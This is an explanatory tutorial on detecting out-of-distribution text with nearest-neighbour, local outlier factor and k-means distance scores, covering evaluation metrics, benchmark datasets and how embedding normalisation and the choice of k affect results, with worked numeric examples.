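# Nearest-neighbour and k-means detection of out-of-distribution text, and the effect of the embedding

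## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means determining whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Distance-based detectors use an encoder to turn each text into a vector, called an embedding, and flag an input if its embedding is far from those of the training texts.

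Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort closely related tasks by their set-ups. Open-set recognition trains a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and tests it on all of them. Novelty detection is the same problem with a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data. In practice, researchers use the names almost interchangeably. Interest in the problem now extends beyond the classifiers that prompted it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, include robustness under distribution shift in their definition of a reliable model.

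A bank's chatbot might use a classifier trained to recognise 77 kinds of request, or intents, such as a lost card or a failed top-up. If a customer asks about a mortgage, which is not among them, the classifier has no output for "something else". Its last step, the softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities that sum to one across the 77 known intents, so it has to assign the question to one of them, and may well do so with high confidence.

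Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, tested this by holding out five of 15 banking intents, chosen because they resemble the other ten, and training classifiers on those ten. The classifiers' confidence on requests from the held-out intents was close to their confidence on requests from the known ones. In one example, they masked the words that questions about a bill's due date share with a known intent, leaving little more than "what day" and "my water". The classifier still labelled what remained as a question about the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

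In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text encoder, on 150 intents and rejected any request if the model's top probability was below a threshold. The model classified 96.2% of the supported requests correctly but caught only 52.3% of the unsupported ones.

### Encode, score, compare

A distance-based detector encodes a text x as a vector h, computes an OOD score from h, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, write the score as f(x) = g(h), where g is the scoring function. Designers usually set the threshold so that about 95% of ID inputs are not flagged.

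The encoder and the score can be changed separately. If one keeps the score and swaps the encoder, any change in detection comes from the embedding.

The sign of the score varies between papers. Zhou and colleagues use a higher score for a less familiar input, and every score below follows that convention. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, negate the distance, so a higher score means a more familiar input. The detector is the same either way, but the inequality that compares the score with the threshold is reversed.

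An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 for each encoder that Zhang and colleagues tested. The encoder produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and these must be reduced to one vector per text, commonly by taking the vector of a special token at the start of the text or by averaging over all tokens. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared these two methods with newsgroup posts as the ID data and found almost identical detection performance. Performance depends much more on whether the encoder is used as released or trained further on the ID data.

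Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are the two recurring measures of closeness. The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. The cosine similarity is the dot product of a and b divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on direction. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank points differently. For example, (3, 0) is at Euclidean distance 2 from (1, 0), while (0.6, 0.8) is closer, at 0.89. By cosine similarity, (3, 0) is closer because it points in the same direction as (1, 0), giving a similarity of 1, compared with 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8).

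The disagreement disappears once every vector has length one. Expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.45, a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 to a distance of about 1.41. Distance rises as cosine falls, so both measures rank a point's neighbours in the same order. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) relies on this relationship, and Sun and colleagues also normalise their vectors before measuring distance. Without normalisation, a detector that uses Euclidean distance also responds to the lengths of the vectors.

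### Baselines from the classifier's own outputs

The usual baselines for distance scores are two scores that don't use distances. Both are calculated from the classifier's raw outputs, or logits, one number f_j for each class j.

The older method is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax gives class j the probability exp(f_j) / Σ exp(f_i), and the OOD score is one minus the largest of these. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, knowing that the probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence. They trained a simple classifier on 15 newsgroups and tested it on posts from five others, where its average top probability was still 65%. The method can still work because confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, even when it is too high in absolute terms.

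The energy score is −log Σ exp(f_j), where f_j is the classifier's logit for class j. Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) because the softmax loses information, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same top probability as logits of 5, −3 and −4, 0.9995, but the energies are about −10 and −5. In their example from images, where the method was first tested, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports the same pattern for an intent classifier, with softmax scores clustered near the maximum for both known and unknown requests and energies further apart.

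Either baseline requires a classifier trained on labelled data. A distance score needs only the vectors, though some versions also make use of labels.

### Domain shift and new-class shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) text can differ from the training data in many ways, and detectors that do well on one kind of OOD text can do badly on another. The most useful distinction is between domain shift and new-class shift. In a domain shift, the text comes from a different source, genre or task, as when a system that classifies film reviews as positive or negative receives a book review. In a new-class shift, the text comes from the same source as the training data but belongs to a class absent from it, as when a customer asks a chatbot to close an account and its training data had no examples of that intent.

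Papers classify these shifts differently. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which vary with the label, and background ones, which do not. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the words of praise stay roughly the same while "movie" is replaced by "book". Classes not seen in training produce a semantic shift. Zhou and colleagues also use the term "semantic shift", but for any input whose true label is not among the training labels, including text from an unrelated task. They call everything else "non-semantic" and would have the classifier accept it. The table shows how each scheme classifies three typical test pairs.

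| ID text → OOD text | Kind of shift | Arora and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Uppaal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews → short ones | Domain | Background | Non-semantic, not OOD | Out-of-domain, background |
| Newsgroup posts → film reviews | Domain | Left out, as a change of task | Semantic | Out-of-domain, semantic |
| News in some categories → news in the others | New-class | Semantic | Semantic | Same-domain |

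A result on "semantic shift" may measure how well a method distinguishes newsgroup posts from film reviews, which is fairly easy, or one news category from another, which is hard.

Arora and colleagues showed in 2021 that the better detection method depends on the kind of shift. They compared softmax confidence with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. When the OOD items were news stories from unseen categories, softmax confidence did better, with an AUROC (explained below; 50% is chance) of 78.9% against 60.2% for perplexity. When short film reviews were ID and long ones were OOD, perplexity did better, with 97.9% against 66.2%. This is because a classifier responds mainly to the features that separate its labels, so a change in other features, such as length, barely affects its confidence, whereas perplexity reacts to every feature of the text.

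Zhang and colleagues found a related gap within intent detection. They gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, ten examples of each of 50 banking intents. It caught 94.0% of requests from outside banking and 79.1% of those from 27 held-out banking intents. Precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 73.3% in the test with requests from outside banking and 55.8% in the test with held-out banking intents.

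Some domain shifts may not need to be flagged, because they don't make a classifier less accurate. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, a sentiment classifier trained on short reviews of films scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of local businesses, so a detector that rejected the business reviews would have discarded mostly correct predictions. But a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from a different collection. Most benchmarks measure only how well a detector catches domain shift, which doesn't show how well it prevents errors.

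### The datasets

Seven English datasets account for most of the experiments on text.

| Dataset | Text | Size and classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups | About 20,000 posts, 20 groups |
| CLINC150 | Short requests to a digital assistant | 22,500 requests in 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope ones |
| Banking77 | Customers' questions to a bank | 13,083 questions, 77 intents |
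| AG News | News stories | Four broad topics |
| NewsCategory | HuffPost news | 41 categories |
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews | 50,000 reviews, positive or negative |
| SST-2 | Sentences and phrases from film reviews | About 70,000 items, positive or negative |

Only CLINC150 comes with its own OOD examples. For the others, researchers either pair two datasets, which gives a domain shift, or hold out some classes, which gives a new-class shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes in 20 Newsgroups and Banking77 as ID and treated the rest as OOD. NewsCategory has separate categories for "Arts", "Arts & Culture" and "Culture & Arts". Uppaal and colleagues kept such near-duplicates on the same side of the split because a detector can hardly tell apart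 classes that mean the same thing.

Banking77 is hard for a similar reason. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a single-domain dataset with deliberately fine distinctions between intents. For example, one customer wants help finding a lost card, and another has found the card and wants to use it again. Their intents differ, but they express them in nearly the same words.

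The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are harder to categorize as one kind of shift. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar in style and often in topic to the supported requests, and give examples such as "How are my sports teams doing". They collected them from crowd workers, partly by using requests that did not match the intent the worker had been asked for. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 of them and found four related to banking and none to credit cards. For a detector that guards only a banking system, they are therefore a domain shift, and good results on them are weak evidence of how well it detects unseen banking requests. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) still tests on both CLINC150 and Banking77.

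### AUROC, AUPR and the two meanings of FPR95

Suppose a detector gives ten requests these OOD scores:

- ID: 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.62
- OOD: 0.41, 0.55, 0.70, 0.78, 0.90

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. Here, the five ID and five OOD scores form 25 pairs. The four lowest ID scores are below all five OOD scores, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs. The remaining ID request, at 0.62, scores below three of the OOD inputs, which gives three more. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

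AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Averaging the precision at each of the five OOD scores gives an AUPR of about 93%. If each ID score appeared ten times, making OOD requests rare, AUROC would stay at 92% but AUPR would drop to about 72%, because the ID request at 0.62 would produce ten false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar gap on Reuters news. They trained on six subjects and held out two, whose stories made up 4.5% of the test set, and got an AUROC of 92% but an AUPR of 56%. When they counted the ID stories as the positive class instead, AUPR was 100%, so readers need to know which class is positive to interpret an AUPR.

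FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is measured at a single threshold, and papers define it in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then count the OOD inputs it also accepts. With five ID requests, that means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 0.62. The detector then also accepts the OOD requests at 0.41 and 0.55, and FPR95 is 40%. Ganguly and colleagues, who screen prompts for harmful content, set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts, then count the safe prompts it flags. If we treat the OOD requests in the same ten scores as the harmful prompts, the threshold must drop to 0.41 to catch all five. The detector then flags one ID request, and FPR95 is 20%.

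Lower is better in both versions of FPR95, but values from the two shouldn't be compared because they measure different errors. Sun and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Uppaal and colleagues count missed OOD inputs, while Arora and colleagues count false alarms and call the metric FAR95.

FPR95 also reveals failures that are not apparent from AUROC. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on newsgroup posts in several ways and used the same nearest-neighbour score to detect image captions. Two of the encoders had nearly equal AUROCs, 93.2% and 93.7%. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of the newsgroup posts, the detector also accepted 85.1% of the captions with one encoder and 29.4% with the other.

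## Distance to the nearest training examples

The most direct distance score is the distance from an input's embedding to the k-th closest training embedding. If that distance is large, the input is probably OOD. Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed this k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance in 2000 for finding outliers in databases. In 2022, Sun and colleagues made the first systematic study of it for OOD detection with deep networks. They used images, but the method works on any vectors, including text embeddings.

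### The algorithm

1. Run every training example through the encoder once and keep its embedding. Sun and colleagues take it from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class outputs.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, so that all of them have length one, and store the resulting vectors z₁, …, zₙ.
3. Encode and normalise the new input in the same way, which gives z*.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from z* to every stored vector and sort the distances. The k-th smallest, r_k(z*), is the OOD score.
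5. Flag the input if r_k(z*) exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a bank's detector uses k = 3 and a threshold of 0.40. A question about a lost card lies at distances 0.12, 0.15 and 0.19 from its three nearest training questions, so it scores 0.19 and passes. A question about a mortgage lies at 0.71, 0.74 and 0.78 from its nearest three. It scores 0.78, and the detector flags it.

The score ignores class labels, although the encoder may have learned from them. It needs no examples of OOD data, and the designer can widen the range of text that counts as familiar by adding vectors to the store. It also does not assume that the training data has a particular shape. The main alternative in 2022, the Mahalanobis distance, treats each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. A standard statistical test on Sun and colleagues' embeddings rejected that shape for every class.

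### Why the distance estimates density

Normalised vectors lie on the surface of a sphere of radius one. If the vectors have m coordinates, the surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe in three-dimensional space has two. Now draw a ball around an input z that just reaches its k-th neighbour. The ball contains k of the n training points, or a share k/n of the data. For a small radius, the patch of surface inside the ball has an area of c·r_k^(m−1), where c is a constant. Dividing the share of the data by the area gives the estimated density of the training data at z:

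p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1)).

In the density estimate, only r_k, the distance to the k-th nearest training example, changes from one input to the next, so ranking inputs from smallest to largest r_k ranks them from highest to lowest estimated density. On an ordinary sphere (m = 3), doubling r_k cuts the estimated density to a quarter.

Sun and colleagues use this estimate to prove that the k-NN rule matches an ideal classifier under certain assumptions. They suppose that a fraction ε of incoming data is OOD. They also suppose that OOD data have the same density, c₀, everywhere that ID data are sparse, and never occur where ID data are dense. The ideal, or Bayes, classifier accepts an input if its probability of being ID is at least some chosen level β. Under these assumptions, that means accepting it if

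p̂(z) ≥ βεc₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)).

Since p̂ falls as r_k rises, this is equivalent to accepting every input whose k-NN distance is below a threshold. The rarer OOD inputs are, the lower the density must be to justify rejecting an input. With β = 0.5 and c₀ = 1, the cut-off density is 1 if half of the inputs are OOD and 0.11 if a tenth are.

The theorem shows only that the k-NN rule is equivalent to a classifier built on estimated densities, and those estimates may be wrong. Sun and colleagues also choose the boundary between "sparse" and "dense" so that the two rules coincide. Much of the result therefore follows from how they set up the problem.

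The assumption of evenly spread OOD data is the bigger limitation for text. It is reasonable for a domain shift in which anything may arrive, but poor for a new-class shift. If a bank's training data include questions about lost cards but none about cards that have been found again, questions about found cards will probably land among the known ones, where the theorem assumes no OOD data occur. This case was much harder in the image experiments. With a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the k-NN detector missed an average of 11.1% of OOD images across five ordinary test sets, but 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

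### What high dimension does to it

The density estimate also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Sun and colleagues cite a bound on its average error that shrinks in line with

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + (1/k)^(1/2).

If k is a thousandth of n, the part of the bound that depends on the dimension m is 0.03 for m = 3 and 0.997 for m = 2,048, the size of the paper's ImageNet embeddings. At that size, the bound gives almost no guarantee.

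Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *TAD-Bench*, a comparison of anomaly detectors on text embeddings, that distances discriminate poorly between points in high-dimensional spaces. For example, two random vectors in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. After normalisation, nearly all distances between such vectors fall between 1.34 and 1.49, so a vector's nearest neighbour is only slightly closer than its farthest.

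A useful encoder, however, puts related inputs in similar directions, so the data occupy far fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates, and distances still vary. Sun and colleagues even found that longer vectors worked better. Their network, trained contrastively to pull images of the same class together, ends in a small extra module that compresses 2,048 numbers to 128. The detector did better with the 2,048 numbers on all four OOD test sets, probably because the compression discards information.

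Detection can fail even with short vectors if the encoder has not captured the difference between in-distribution and OOD examples. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors, including k-NN, on embeddings of materials with only 64 to 256 dimensions. All 15 had average AUROCs between 49% and 54%, in some tasks because the embeddings held no signal that could be found, even by a classifier trained on labelled OOD examples.

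### Why vector length matters

The method can fail without step 2 of the algorithm. For example, there might be a single training vector, (3, 0), and two inputs. The ID input, (8, 0.5), points in nearly the same direction as the training vector but is much longer. The OOD input, (1, 1), is short and points in a different direction.

| Input | Distance before normalising | Distance after normalising |
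|---|---|---|
| ID: (8, 0.5) | 5.02 | 0.06 |
| OOD: (1, 1) | 2.24 | 0.77 |

Before normalisation, the detector considers the OOD input the more familiar of the two. Afterwards the order is right, by a wide margin.

The same thing happened on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues found that their network produced longer vectors for ID images than for OOD ones. Long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so ID images often had large k-NN distances. Normalising the vectors lowered FPR95, here the share of OOD images missed, by 61 points to 38.5%, so the unnormalised version must have missed nearly all of them.

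A gain of that size depends on the encoder. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined a wider range of image networks and found that OOD vectors are not always shorter than ID ones. Lengths also vary much more between classes in some networks than in others. Normalisation removes all of these differences, including any that would have helped detection. For a new text encoder, it is easy to run the detector with and without normalisation on held-out data, and the 61-point gain does not predict how large the difference will be.

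### Choosing k

When k is small, the score depends on a few individual training examples. Increasing k averages over more of them, but it also widens the ball around the input, which may then take in regions that have little to do with the input. As a result, one part of the error bound falls as k grows and the other rises.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values don't transfer to other datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 50th neighbour of a typical image can easily belong to the same class. Banking77 has only about 170 questions per intent. With k = 1,000, the neighbours of any question would span at least five intents, and the score would measure how close the question is to banking in general. That might still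 catch a question about football, but it would be little help in detecting a banking question whose intent is missing from the training data. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), another comparison of detectors on text embeddings, uses k = 3.

Another possible score is the average distance to all k nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that this average and the distance to the k-th neighbour performed about equally well when each used its best k. They preferred the k-th distance because the density argument applies to it directly.

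The choice of k also determines how well the detector handles stray training points. Suppose the bank's training data contains a mortgage question by mistake, at a distance of 0.05 from the new mortgage question in the earlier example. The new question's three smallest distances are now 0.05, 0.71 and 0.74. With k = 1, it scores 0.05, lower than the 0.12 of the question about a lost card, and is accepted. With k = 3, it scores 0.74, only slightly less than before. Averaging the three distances gives 0.50, which is still above the threshold of 0.40 but much closer to it. In general, a detector that uses the k-th distance will miss such an input only if at least k stray points lie near it.

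Stray points are common even in well-studied data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) checked images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier review could not assign to any class. They confirmed that 655 of the set's 50,000 images (1.3%) show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". ImageNet's training images may well contain similar mistakes.

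A larger k won't help if the outliers come in groups. Cao and colleagues deliberately left the anomalies in the data that their detectors searched. One of their datasets had 4,825 ordinary text messages and 144 spam messages. The spam formed compact clusters, so each spam message had other spam close by. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, the k-NN detector had an AUROC of 32.1%, which means it usually rated spam as more familiar than ordinary messages. On the same vectors, a method that looks for extreme values in each coordinate separately reached 88.2%. The embedding had separated the spam well enough, and k-NN failed because the reference data contained spam.

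Plain k-NN does not use labels, so an incorrect label can do harm only through the encoder, if the encoder learned from the labels. A training question about a lost card that is labelled "failed top-up" is still a valid example of banking text. Some variants of k-NN do use labels when scoring. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes one that finds the k-NN distance to each class separately, takes the smallest, and subtracts the average distance to the remaining classes. This lowers the score of inputs that clearly belong to one class, but it also lets mislabelled examples distort the score. It can also make mistakes that plain k-NN would not. For example, an ID input at distance 1 from its own class and 4 from the others scores −3. An OOD input at distance 5 from one class and 9 from the others scores −4, so it appears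 more familiar than the ID input even though it is far from every class.

### Search time and keeping a sample

The detector has to store the training vectors and search them for every input. At four bytes per number, ImageNet's 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers take up about 10 gigabytes. The questions in Banking77, as vectors of 768 numbers, take up only 40 megabytes, so storage and search time hardly matter for most commonly used text datasets.

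Search libraries such as Faiss can handle larger collections. Sun and colleagues used Faiss with an index that compares the input with every stored vector. Faiss also offers approximate indexes, which group the vectors in advance and search only the most promising groups. These can search billions of vectors in milliseconds, but they may overlook a true neighbour and return a more distant one. As long as the index computes distances exactly, this can only raise the score, so the mistakes lead to false alarms rather than missed OOD inputs. A threshold set with the same index already allows for most of this.

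A simpler way to save time is to keep a random sample of the training data. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of ImageNet and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The ratio k/n stays the same, so the ball around an input has to cover the same share of the data and its radius should be about the same. The estimate is noisier because it uses ten points, but FPR95 rose only from 38.5% with all the data to 39.2% with the sample. The time to process an image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for the maximum softmax probability, which requires no search.

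This worked because ImageNet has over a thousand images per class, so a 1% sample keeps about a dozen of each. A 1% sample of Banking77 would contain 130 questions, fewer than two per intent, and would probably miss some intents entirely. Requests with those intents would look OOD. There is little reason to sample a text dataset of that size.

### The ImageNet results of 2022

Sun and colleagues compared scores on two versions of the same image network, one trained as an ordinary classifier and the other with a contrastive objective that uses the class labels. SSD+ is an earlier method that applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained embeddings. The results are averages over four OOD test sets.

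| Training of the network | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Maximum softmax probability | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary classifier | Energy | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary classifier | Mahalanobis | 87.4% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary classifier | k-NN, all data | 54.7% | 84.4% |
| Contrastive | SSD+ (Mahalanobis) | 63.2% | 80.1% |
| Contrastive | k-NN, all data | 38.5% | 90.9% |
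| Contrastive | k-NN, 1% of data | 39.2% | 90.6% |

With contrastive training, k-NN missed far fewer OOD images than SSD+. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which they think make it less plausible that the embeddings form Gaussian clouds, as SSD+ assumes.

Without contrastive training, the case for k-NN is weaker. The energy score had a higher average AUROC than k-NN, 86.2% against 84.4%. k-NN had a lower average FPR95, but only because of one test set of close-up textures, on which it missed 10.9% of the images and energy missed 53.7%. Energy missed fewer images on the other three test sets, which show plants and animals, scenes, and places. The largest of these gaps was on places, where energy missed 64.9% and k-NN 78.2%. So the strong result in 2022 came from combining k-NN with a suitable embedding, and changing the embedding mattered more than replacing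 energy with k-NN. Changing the embedding after training also helped. When Sun and colleagues capped unusually large values inside the contrastive network, FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 26.5%.

### Uneven density and the local outlier factor

A single threshold on k-NN distance is a problem if some classes are much more compact than others. Customers who have lost a card tend to use similar words, so their questions may lie about 0.05 apart. General complaints are more varied and may lie 0.40 apart. Suppose an OOD question lies 0.20 from the lost-card cluster. That is four times the usual spacing there but half the k-NN distance of an ordinary complaint, so any threshold low enough to flag the question would also flag the complaint.

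The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing an input's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The definition, as in *Steganographer Identification* (2019), has three parts:

- The k-distance of a training point is the distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
- The reachability distance from an input x to a neighbour o is the distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. This stops very small distances from dominating the result.
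- The local reachability density of x is one divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbours.

The LOF of x is the average local reachability density of its neighbours divided by its own. In the example, the lost-card questions have a density of 1/0.05 = 20 and the OOD question has a density of 1/0.20 = 5, so its LOF is 20/5 = 4. An ordinary complaint and its neighbours all have a density of 1/0.40 = 2.5, so the complaint's LOF is 1 and the OOD question now gets the higher score.

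LOF was originally a way of finding outliers within a dataset. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021) explains how to apply it to new inputs by computing the densities of all training points in advance, then finding each input's neighbours among them and comparing its density with theirs. The paper also tries a version with cosine distance and a separate LOF model for each class, using the model for the class the network predicts.

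In tests, this correction has often failed to improve detection. Sun and colleagues applied LOF and k-NN to the same contrastively trained CIFAR-10 embeddings, with k = 50 for each. LOF missed 40.1% of OOD images, compared with 11.1% for k-NN. Cao and colleagues also found LOF weaker than k-NN on text. With OpenAI's largest embedding model, LOF's average AUROC over six datasets was 55.6%, compared with 65.0% for k-NN.

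One possible reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that contrastive training already makes all the classes compact, so there is little unevenness left to correct. LOF can then exaggerate differences that don't matter. If the points in a cluster are 0.01 apart, an ID input 0.04 away has the same LOF of 4 as the OOD question above, even though the ID input is very close to the training data. LOF makes more sense for embeddings in which some classes are much more spread out than others, which one can check by comparing typical k-NN distances class by class.

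### How k-NN compares in 2025 and 2026

The advantage of k-NN over the Mahalanobis distance that Sun and colleagues reported has not held up on images. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, averaging over five OOD test sets. They also divided each vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, a step that had made a large difference to k-NN.

| Score | Average FPR95 over 44 networks |
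|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| k-NN | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised vectors | 34.9% |

The normalised Mahalanobis distance beat k-NN on all 44 networks. Whether k-NN beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on how the network was trained. In 2022, Sun and colleagues had tested a vision transformer, a type of image network, and k-NN beat Mahalanobis on all four test sets. Müller and Hein tested a transformer of the same size that was trained differently, and k-NN missed 54.3% of OOD images while Mahalanobis missed only 25.7%. On a contrastively trained network similar to the one in the 2022 experiments, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of OOD images, k-NN missed 47.0%, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 44.5%.

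Rozumnyi and colleagues ran a harder test, using the 655 stray ImageNet images as OOD data. The ID and OOD images therefore came from the same collection and often looked alike, as with a tayra someone had labelled a weasel. This is close to a pure new-class shift. None of the 21 detectors did well on any of eight networks, and the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. K-NN missed between 75.3% and 91.5% of the images. Two normalised versions of the Mahalanobis distance missed fewer on all eight networks, and the maximum softmax probability missed fewer on seven. That fits the weakness in the theorem, since these images fall where the training data are dense. K-NN gives every direction in the embedding equal weight, while a classifier has at least learned which features separate the known classes.

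The evidence on text is more favourable to k-NN. Xiao and Fan found that deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as k-NN on embeddings from large language models. Cao and colleagues counted k-NN among the more robust methods at default settings, although it failed on spam. Neither comparison included the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which outperformed k-NN on images.

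## Distance to cluster centres

A k-NN detector keeps every training vector, including outliers. A more compact detector replaces each group of nearby training vectors with their average, the cluster centre, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest centre. The standard algorithm for finding the centres is k-means. The k in k-means is the number of centres, written M below to avoid confusion with the unrelated k in k-NN.

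### The k-means algorithm

1. Pick M starting centres, for example M random training vectors.
2. Assign each training vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

The OOD score of a new input with embedding h is its distance to the nearest of the centres μ₁, …, μ_M:

s(h) = min over m of ‖h − μ_m‖.

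Suppose the training points are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 11 and 12, and we run k-means with two centres that start at 0 and 1.

| Round | Groups | New centres | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0}, {1, 2, 5, 10, 11, 12} | 0 and 6.83 | 114.8 |
| 2 | {0, 1, 2}, {5, 10, 11, 12} | 1 and 9.5 | 31 |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2, 5}, {10, 11, 12} | 2 and 11 | 16 |

Nothing changes in the fourth round, so the algorithm stops. The last column shows the sum of the squared distances from each training point to its centre. This total can never rise, because step 2 assigns every point to its closest centre and step 3 moves each centre to the average of its group, which is the position with the smallest total squared distance to the group's points.

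The algorithm can still stop at a poor solution. If the three centres start at 2, 10 and 11, they end at 2, 10 and 11.5, with a total of 14.5. The best three centres are 1, 5 and 11, with a total of 4. Practitioners therefore run k-means from several sets of starting centres, or use k-means++, a 2007 method that tends to pick starting centres far apart.

### Which errors each method makes

Suppose the two centres are 2 and 11, and the training point 5 is a stray that doesn't belong in the data. A new input at 5.2 has a 1-NN distance (k-NN with k = 1) of only 0.2, because the stray is next to it. Its distance to the nearest centre is 3.2, while that of an ordinary input at 0 is 2. A threshold of 2.5 on the centre distance therefore flags 5.2 and accepts 0. A 1-NN detector could flag 5.2 only with a threshold below 0.2, which would also flag most new inputs, since even the ordinary training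 points are 1 apart.

K-means makes its own mistakes at the edges of clusters. An input at 9 is outside the group 10, 11 and 12, but its distance to the centre at 11 is 2. The ordinary input at 0 is also 2 from its nearest centre, so any threshold that flags 9 also flags 0. This is partly because the stray pulls the left centre from 1 to 2. Gulati and colleagues describe both errors, noting that k-NN can accept an OOD text close to an outlier in the training data, while k-means can reject an ID text at the edge of a cluster.

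K-NN may be right about the input at 5.2. If the training point at 5 is the bank's only one about foreign cheques, the input may be another valid question about them, in which case k-means raises a false alarm. K-means gives little weight to isolated training points, which helps when they are mistakes but does harm when they are rare, valid requests. A larger k in k-NN has a similar effect. With k = 2, the input at 5.2 scores 3.2 and the input at 0 scores 1, a wider gap than k-means gives.

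A simple correction for clusters of different sizes is to divide an input's distance to a centre by the average distance between that centre and its own training points. *SHRUG-FM* (2025) does this for satellite images, where storing all the embeddings from pretraining was not feasible. In the example, the averages are 1.5 for the left cluster and 0.67 for the right. The inputs at 0, 5.2 and 9 now score 1.33, 2.13 and 3, so a single threshold can accept the first and flag the other two.

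### The number of centres

The number of centres determines how much detail the detector keeps. The table shows the best centres for the seven training points and the resulting scores.

| M | Centres | Score of 0 (ordinary) | Score of 5.2 (near the stray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.86 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2, 11 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 11 | 1 | 0.2 |
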